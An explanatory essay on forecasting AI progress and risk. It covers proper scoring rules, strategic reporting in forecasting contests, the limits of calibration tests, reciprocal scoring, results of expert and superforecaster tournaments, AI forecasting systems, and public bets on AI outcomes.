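Few organisations pay forecasters according to their scores, and most instead run contests that reward only the best. The Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on world politics, gave its top 2% the title of *superforecaster*, a term now used for people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

A proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts when the forecaster with the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely, even though their expected Brier score is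 worse.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science competition website Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. He said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved that asking more questions does not ensure that contestants report honestly. Many people had assumed it would, since luck matters less over a long contest. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure which way each event will go, while all the others say 50% every time and so score 0.25. If the leader honestly reports 90%, they score below 0.25 only if more than 70% of the events go the expected way. If they report 70%, they need only more than 60%. Their average score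 will probably be worse, but they are more likely to win. So contests can push weak forecasters towards extreme numbers and strong ones towards the crowd. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay roughly honest when both think they could win and neither can know much about what the other will report.

Witkowski and colleagues' remedy is to award the prize by lottery, with better scores earning better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning could be one half plus half the difference between their scores. A forecaster can then raise their chance only by improving their expected score, so honesty gives the best odds. But a single lottery only slightly favors the better forecaster. If the event in the 80% and 90% example happens, the better forecaster has only a 51.5% chance of winning. With a separate lottery for each event and the prize going to whoever wins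 the most lotteries, the best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, catches some bad forecasters. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) quotes results from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected ten-year forecasts by pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

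But calibration is easy to achieve without being useful. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. Three forecasters could do as follows:

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Variation within each forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

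The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first, calibration error, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often rain followed it. The second, *refinement*, is how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is badly calibrated but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, and anyone who notices the pattern can correct the numbers.

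That example depends on knowing that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated over time, whatever the weather does, by choosing some forecasts at random. Their later proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to announce the chance of rain each day, the forecaster could repeat it, rounded off, and be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that some randomised strategy works just as well without the announcement.

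Researchers looked for harder tests, such as checking calibration separately on even days or on days after rain, but an ignorant forecaster can pass those too. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and is very likely to pass someone who knows the true probabilities, then some strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass with the same probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

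Forecasters who don't know the subject find it much harder to pass a test alongside someone who does. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. In the rain example, it always rains on days when one forecaster says 100% and the other says 50%, so the second fails. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, an ignorant rival can pass only in a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense.

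An AI developer could look calibrated simply by giving every model the historical average, even if this missed one that was unusually dangerous. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which would reward a rival who spotted the dangerous model. Calibration still helps people who rely on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that people who act on calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by treating, say, every 20% as some other number, whatever they stand to gain or lose. But a calibrated forecaster would pass that test even if their forecasts were too vague to help with any particular decision.

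### Warnings that change the outcome

The proof that honest reporting earns the best expected score also assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Suppose a security evaluator finds a flaw in an AI system and thinks attackers have a 30% chance of exploiting it if nobody acts. The developer repairs any flaw rated 20% or higher, and a repair cuts the chance to 2%. If the evaluator reports 30%, the developer repairs the flaw and the true chance becomes 2%, but if the evaluator reports 2%, the true chance stays at 30%.

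No report can be accurate. Reporting exactly 20%, the smallest number that triggers a repair, gives the lowest expected Brier penalty, even though the evaluator never believes that number. An evaluator who reported 30% for a hundred such flaws would see only about two attacks. Their record would look like a long series of false alarms, although every warning was right about what would have happened without it. Similarly, a low estimate can cause an accident by making people careless.

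One response is to ask for two probabilities, one if the developer makes the repair and one if it doesn't, and to grade whichever applies. This is fairer to the evaluator, but the two numbers can mislead anyone who compares them to see whether repairs work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the Covid pandemic. Governments were more likely to require masks when deaths were high, so a forecaster could sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one while believing that mandates save lives. Likewise, if developers delay only their most dangerous models, the delayed models may cause more accidents than the others even if delays help.

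Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Decision-makers need that answer, but nobody can check it for a policy that was never tried, so an ordinary scoring rule can't be used to grade it.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts about the distant future have the same problem, because a forecaster can't wait until 2100 to be paid a bonus for an estimate made today. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

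*Reciprocal scoring* grades people on how well they predict other skilled forecasters. In Karger and colleagues' version, an organiser recruits people with strong track records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person's bonus depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. The truth is the natural answer to choose if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for it.

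Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can have more than one stable outcome. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. If the prize depends only on agreement, each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer loses. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the research regardless, the others must do it as well to match that person's answer.

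Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people for ten forecasts on topics such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. They offered one group $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts under Brier scoring, offered another the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and gave a control group no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

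This is good evidence that people work harder when they have to predict a skilled panel, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they still had a reason to forecast accurately. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the set-up was much closer to *proxy scoring*, which grades people against a trusted outside estimate, than to two groups grading each other.

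A second study did use two teams. In August 2020, about two dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under various policies. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of their rankings fit later research, including the low ranking they gave to bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But they rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

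The forecasters were too optimistic about the death toll. Their median forecast for 2020, assuming no sudden change in policy, was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Other forecasts made at the time for 2020 were similar, so the forecasters may have done as well as anyone could. But reciprocal scoring rewards two teams for agreeing, even if they agree because they read the same studies and made the same mistake. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

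The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting the consensus, and the most valuable forecast may be one that departs from it. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who answered 2026 in the 2024 survey of AI researchers would have received a terrible score for being 28 years from the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They may have been better judges of risk, or people with moderate views may find it easier to guess what others think.

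Private information makes the objection stronger. Karger and colleagues accept that a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing from it if the other team hasn't seen it. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That works for published information, but it would not help an AI company's safety researcher who has watched an unreleased model fail a test that no outsider knows about. To get the best score, the researcher would have to forecast as if the test had never happened.

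## What forecasting tournaments show about AI forecasts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. He began asking a growing range of experts for political and economic predictions and checking which came true. He published the results as a book in 2005. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recalls that the experts did barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which for a yes-or-no question means always forecasting 50%.

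The Good Judgment Project, the world politics tournament that Tetlock helped lead from 2011, looked for people who could forecast more accurately. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, where lower is better. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), pooled forecasts from superforecasters averaged 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for pooled forecasts from regular participants.

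Scoring forecasts gave people without credentials a way to prove that they could forecast, and many more people now publish predictions that others can check. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. But tournament scores come from clearly worded questions, mostly with answers due soon, and the danger from a new AI system can rarely be put as a question of that kind.

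### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were more accurate on short-range questions tended to share a particular view of long-range risk. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

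*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts well, an early use of reciprocal scoring.

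The debates changed few minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Some of them concerned AI progress, and for four benchmarks, meaning standard tests of ability, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

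| What AI achieved | Superforecasters gave it | Domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent. A single mistake about how fast AI was improving could explain all four results, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that.

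Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that luck could easily produce. The experts had been too hopeful about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and green technology expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. They were right about AI, but perhaps only because people tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on.

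Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. They did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Pooling everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they showed no advantage over extending the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works poorly for a benchmark whose scores are climbing, but anyone can extend a trend line for free. An official paying for a forecast should therefore ask whether the forecaster has ever been more accurate than a trend line.

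### What a good record cannot show

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on catastrophe. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

Forecasting skill may still help with long-range questions despite this result. Nearly all the participants were good forecasters, and luck can greatly affect scores on just 38 questions, so the tournament could easily have missed a real connection. But it also had a problem that more participants wouldn't have solved. The people most worried about AI and the people least worried gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes cannot show which group is right.

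The same is true of the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and another gave it 0.1%. If the first forecaster spread that risk evenly over the years, they would have put the chance of extinction by 2025 at about 0.4%. Humanity's survival to 2025 therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.004.

A strong forecasting record is therefore a good reason to trust someone's 20% forecast that AI will pass a particular test next year, but a much weaker reason to trust their 1% forecast of extinction. Regulators who cite superforecasters on AI catastrophe are relying on a skill that nobody has tested on catastrophes.

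An incorrect short-range forecast can still matter if a long-range estimate depended on it. Someone who gave AI catastrophe a low probability because they expected slow progress should reconsider after AI won an olympiad gold that they had thought 2.3% likely. They have less reason to reconsider if their estimate was low because they thought powerful AI would be easy to control.

Some later questions may separate the camps better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on that question, but it won't show whether such a system is dangerous.

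### Forecasts since the tournament

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his findings. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the scores by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants in a separate tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark progress, even though the tournament offered money for accuracy.

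The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, known as LEAP, whose monthly surveys track what experts and the public expect from AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The second survey (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or policy researchers, so the "expert" view in these surveys is not mainly that of people who build AI.

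Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. These forecasts were too low, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The set had only 15 problems, though, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

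Forecasters in the spring 2026 survey predicted *time horizons*, METR's measure of how long a software task AI can handle. A time horizon of three hours at 80% success means AI succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. When the survey opened in April, the best result was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

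By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Since the previous summer they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They may have learned from their misses, which people can avoid much more easily if they never write down a forecast.

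Another group did better on benchmarks. At about the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
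| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were unusually willing to predict fast progress, which helped their accuracy on benchmarks. In August 2025 Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts but lower than what the AI Digest's readers had already predicted for the end of 2025.

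Even these forecasters underestimated one danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert training. OpenAI sets the rating itself, so they also had to guess how willing it would be to announce a higher one, and Epoch AI thinks some overestimated its reluctance.

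Todd's comparison in October 2026 covered the widest range of forecasters. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that events promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

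Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are a doubling.

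Company leaders did well in this comparison, but that doesn't show they are the best judges. They seldom state probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. They also had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, and might have made the same predictions if AI had stalled. Because AI sped up over these 18 months, someone promoting a product could have been as accurate as a careful analyst. On the wider economy, the more cautious forecasts have been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

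### How the choice of questions changes the result

The AI Digest's forecasters would look excellent if the survey had covered only FrontierMath, far too cautious if it had covered only revenue, and too excitable if it had covered only public concern. An assessor who picks the questions after seeing the answers can therefore choose how good the forecasts look, and even one who picks them beforehand can favour subjects they know well.

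State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next year in each edition and grades them in the following one. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. An analysis of the predictions up to 2024, which gave half credit for partly right ones, scored those about industry at 75% and those about geopolitics or investment at 38%. A few more industry predictions each year would have raised the overall score even if the forecasters' judgment had been no better.

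It is hard to say whether 33 hits out of 69 is good, because the predictions carry no probabilities. The result is impressive if most of the events looked about 20% likely beforehand, but poor if they looked 70% likely. The forecasters also decide which of their own predictions count as partly right, and in the latest round they put half in that category. To their credit, they publish a reason for each verdict and keep to the deadlines. For example, in 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

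AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research, predicted change that was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its creators found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's account Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

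One way to prevent favourable selection is to give everyone the same list of questions. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Carlini (2024) published about 30, with answers due over the following years. Half ask for the probability of an event. The other half ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure contains the answer. If many more than one answer in ten falls outside the ranges, the forecasters were overconfident. Carlini expects a lot of overconfidence, because many people tell him confidently what AI will do, and he thinks that five years earlier they would have been equally confident and completely wrong. His view is an impression from conversations, but the survey results can test it. People who leave an email address are sent their old answers every January until 2030.

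Forecasters who write their own questions can at least vary the difficulty. For *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose five areas, including mathematics and video, and wrote two predictions for each, one about a task the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one about a harder task with about a 20% chance. If those estimates are sound, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Managing all ten would suggest that the forecaster had underestimated AI.

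### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final number.

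By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always said 50% would score 50, so even the best forecasters scored closer to 50 than to 100.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different questions today, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has a business to defend, objects more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their numbers, although the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials had shown that teams do better. It also notes that when an earlier model, GPT-4.5, could see prediction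 market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system can score well by copying market prices without adding any information to them.

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which hand-picked professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots together trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026. Chance would usually produce a gap that small between equally skilled groups. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, though the top places in any one season depend partly on luck.

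Rough parity on ordinary questions does not extend to every kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems much worse at conditional forecasts, such as how a policy would change the crime rate if a government adopted it. Experts he spoke to still thought them worse at this than the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a civilisation-building strategy game, to test forecasts of what a decision causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

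AI systems are also poor at forecasting AI. According to Alexander, in early summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September OpenAI released an AI solution to one. These forecasters were much closer than the researchers who had expected a solution around 2054, but the AI forecasters did not correct the human tendency to underestimate AI.

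### Who answers for a machine's forecast

Developers keep the versions of a forecasting program that score well and discard the rest, so scores affect its forecasts even though prize money and embarrassment cannot make it more careful. This selection could do more to make a program's forecasts accurate than a small bonus does for a person's. But developers can select only on questions with known answers, so the method does little to improve estimates of unprecedented dangers.

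*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that when AI systems are tested on old questions, information from after the supposed forecast date can leak into the test, so that a system appears to predict what it has already read. The reliable method is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but by then the company may be selling a newer version with no track record. A language model can at least build a new record quickly. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week.

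If a hospital acts on an AI forecast and suffers a loss, only a person or a company can compensate it. The assessor is whoever issues the forecast as a basis for decisions, which might be the developer, a consultant who passes on the system's output or the hospital's own analyst. Each can blame another unless they have agreed beforehand who is responsible. If many hospitals and regulators consult the same system, one error will affect them all, whereas human advisers might have disagreed with one another.

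xAI and Google DeepMind, which both have forecasting systems near the top of ForecastBench, also develop the kind of AI that people most want forecasts about. If one of them used its own system to estimate the danger of its next model, the developer's conflict of interest would still be there, but it would be harder to see. Harford worries more generally about powerful companies controlling highly accurate forecasts, because people often use predictions to shape the future as well as describe it. He adds that experts and officials learn from working through a forecast together, and they lose that if they only read a machine's answer.

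### What tournament forecasters stand to lose

Participants in most tournaments risk very little. They give up their time and may miss a prize, but they never owe money, so a forecaster who is disastrously wrong loses no more than one who narrowly misses a prize. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Carlini's survey keeps answers anonymous unless people choose otherwise. Developers who enter bots on Metaculus compete for a share of $175,000 a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), and they also owe nothing if their bots forecast badly.

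Scores also tend to give every question equal weight, however much depends on the answer. Suppose an organiser averaged Brier scores across the 38 questions. Giving olympiad gold a 2.3% chance instead of the experts' 8.6% would add about 0.12 to the penalty on that question, but only 0.003 to the average. A slightly better forecast of the price of hydrogen could offset that, even though the olympiad question matters far more to a student choosing between mathematics and another career.

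Professional forecasters have more to lose, because Good Judgment and the AI forecasting companies depend on clients who can leave, and a public run of bad forecasts would make new clients harder to find. That gives them a reason to be accurate on the questions their clients ask, especially those that resolve before the contract is up for renewal. But a client who leaves after a bad forecast does not recover the losses it caused, and people who relied on a published forecast without paying for it have no business to take elsewhere.

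## Bets, prediction markets and bonds on AI outcomes

A bettor whose forecast is wrong pays whoever took the other side. In August 2026 five people bet on whether AI will soon make the American economy grow explosively. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it won't. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter before the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier.

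A *staked prediction* is a forecast whose author loses money or another asset if it fails. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written terms of one such bet, shows how much detail both sides need before they can settle it. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. But nobody has deposited any money, so the winners may have to trust the losers to honor the bet more than seven years after making it.

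### What accepting a bet reveals

Suppose someone stakes a dollars to win b dollars on an event they think has probability p. They gain on average when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to:

p > a / (a + b)

The fast-growth side stakes $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 60/300, or 20%. If all five bettors care only about their average winnings, three of them think the chance is above 20% and two think it is below. The bet doesn't show how far above or below, since someone who thought the chance was 21% and someone who thought it was 95% would both take the fast-growth side.

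*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* also gives each bettor's estimate of the chance of a crash, about 25% for one and about 4% for the other. The first expects to gain on average from any bet on a crash that pays more than $3 for each dollar staked, and the second expects to gain from offering anything less than $24. Any odds in between would suit both of them, so the odds they chose reflect their bargaining as much as their views on AI.

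People may also accept a bet for reasons other than average winnings. Someone who owns a lot of shares in AI companies might bet against explosive growth as a kind of insurance, because if they lost the bet, their shares would have made them rich enough to pay.

The bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* is even harder to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, will give $20,000 to a charity that the AI critic Gary Marcus chooses if AI can do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can do eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By the formula, Brundage had to be more than 91% sure of winning and Marcus had to give himself only a 9% chance, but they warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both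 have promised to donate the same amounts whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

That bet is still open, but some people who bet on slow progress have already lost. The researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, these included scores above 80% on every part of MMLU and above 90% on MATH. Tournament forecasters also underestimated AI on these two tests. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early and paid.

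Barnett did better against the economist Bryan Caplan, at least at first. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics exam, Caplan bet Barnett in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get As on five of his six most recent exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had changed his mind. He would have seen GPT-4's result without a bet, but it was harder to explain away because he had already said in public what would prove him wrong.

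Two people can get some of the benefit of a bet by writing down their probabilities. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold score, which Yudkowsky had rated at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Their exchange, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, shows how much the choice of question matters. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, and the models won gold without solving it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

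### Betting on human extinction

Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, but a pessimist can still bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic hands over money now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if people are still alive.

Suppose the repayment is $1,000 in ten years and the interest rate is 4%. If certain, that repayment is worth 1,000 / 1.04¹⁰, or about $676, today. The pessimist thinks extinction by then is 50% likely, so the promise to repay costs them half of that on average, or $338. The sceptic thinks extinction is 1% likely, so they value the promise at 99% of $676, or $669. Any payment now between about $338 and $669 suits both.

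In January 2017, Caplan made a bet with Yudkowsky about whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted a similar bet, taking $250 from Caplan and agreeing to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan calls this a much better deal for himself because he will double his money in under four years.

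A bank loan has much the same effect as these bets, because the borrower gets money now and never has to repay it if the world ends. A reader of *Betting on bad futures* said that the way to bet on the end of the world is to take out loans. In the example with $1,000, a pessimist who can borrow at 4% would get $676 from a bank for the same promise, which is more than the sceptic would offer, however sure the pessimist is of doom. The bet makes financial sense only for a pessimist who can't borrow cheaply. At 10% interest, a bank would lend just $386 against the $1,000, so any offer from the sceptic between $386 and $669 would be better.

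These bets are weak evidence of what anyone believes. Yudkowsky's terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan describes his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. Colbourn's terms amount to at least 19%. Someone who accepts that rate may be unable to get a cheaper loan, or may think the publicity for their warning is worth the extra cost.

Caplan argues that if AI pessimists believed what they say, they would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. But a person who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the debt. Many pessimists would also rather spend their money on preventing the disaster than on enjoying the time before it.

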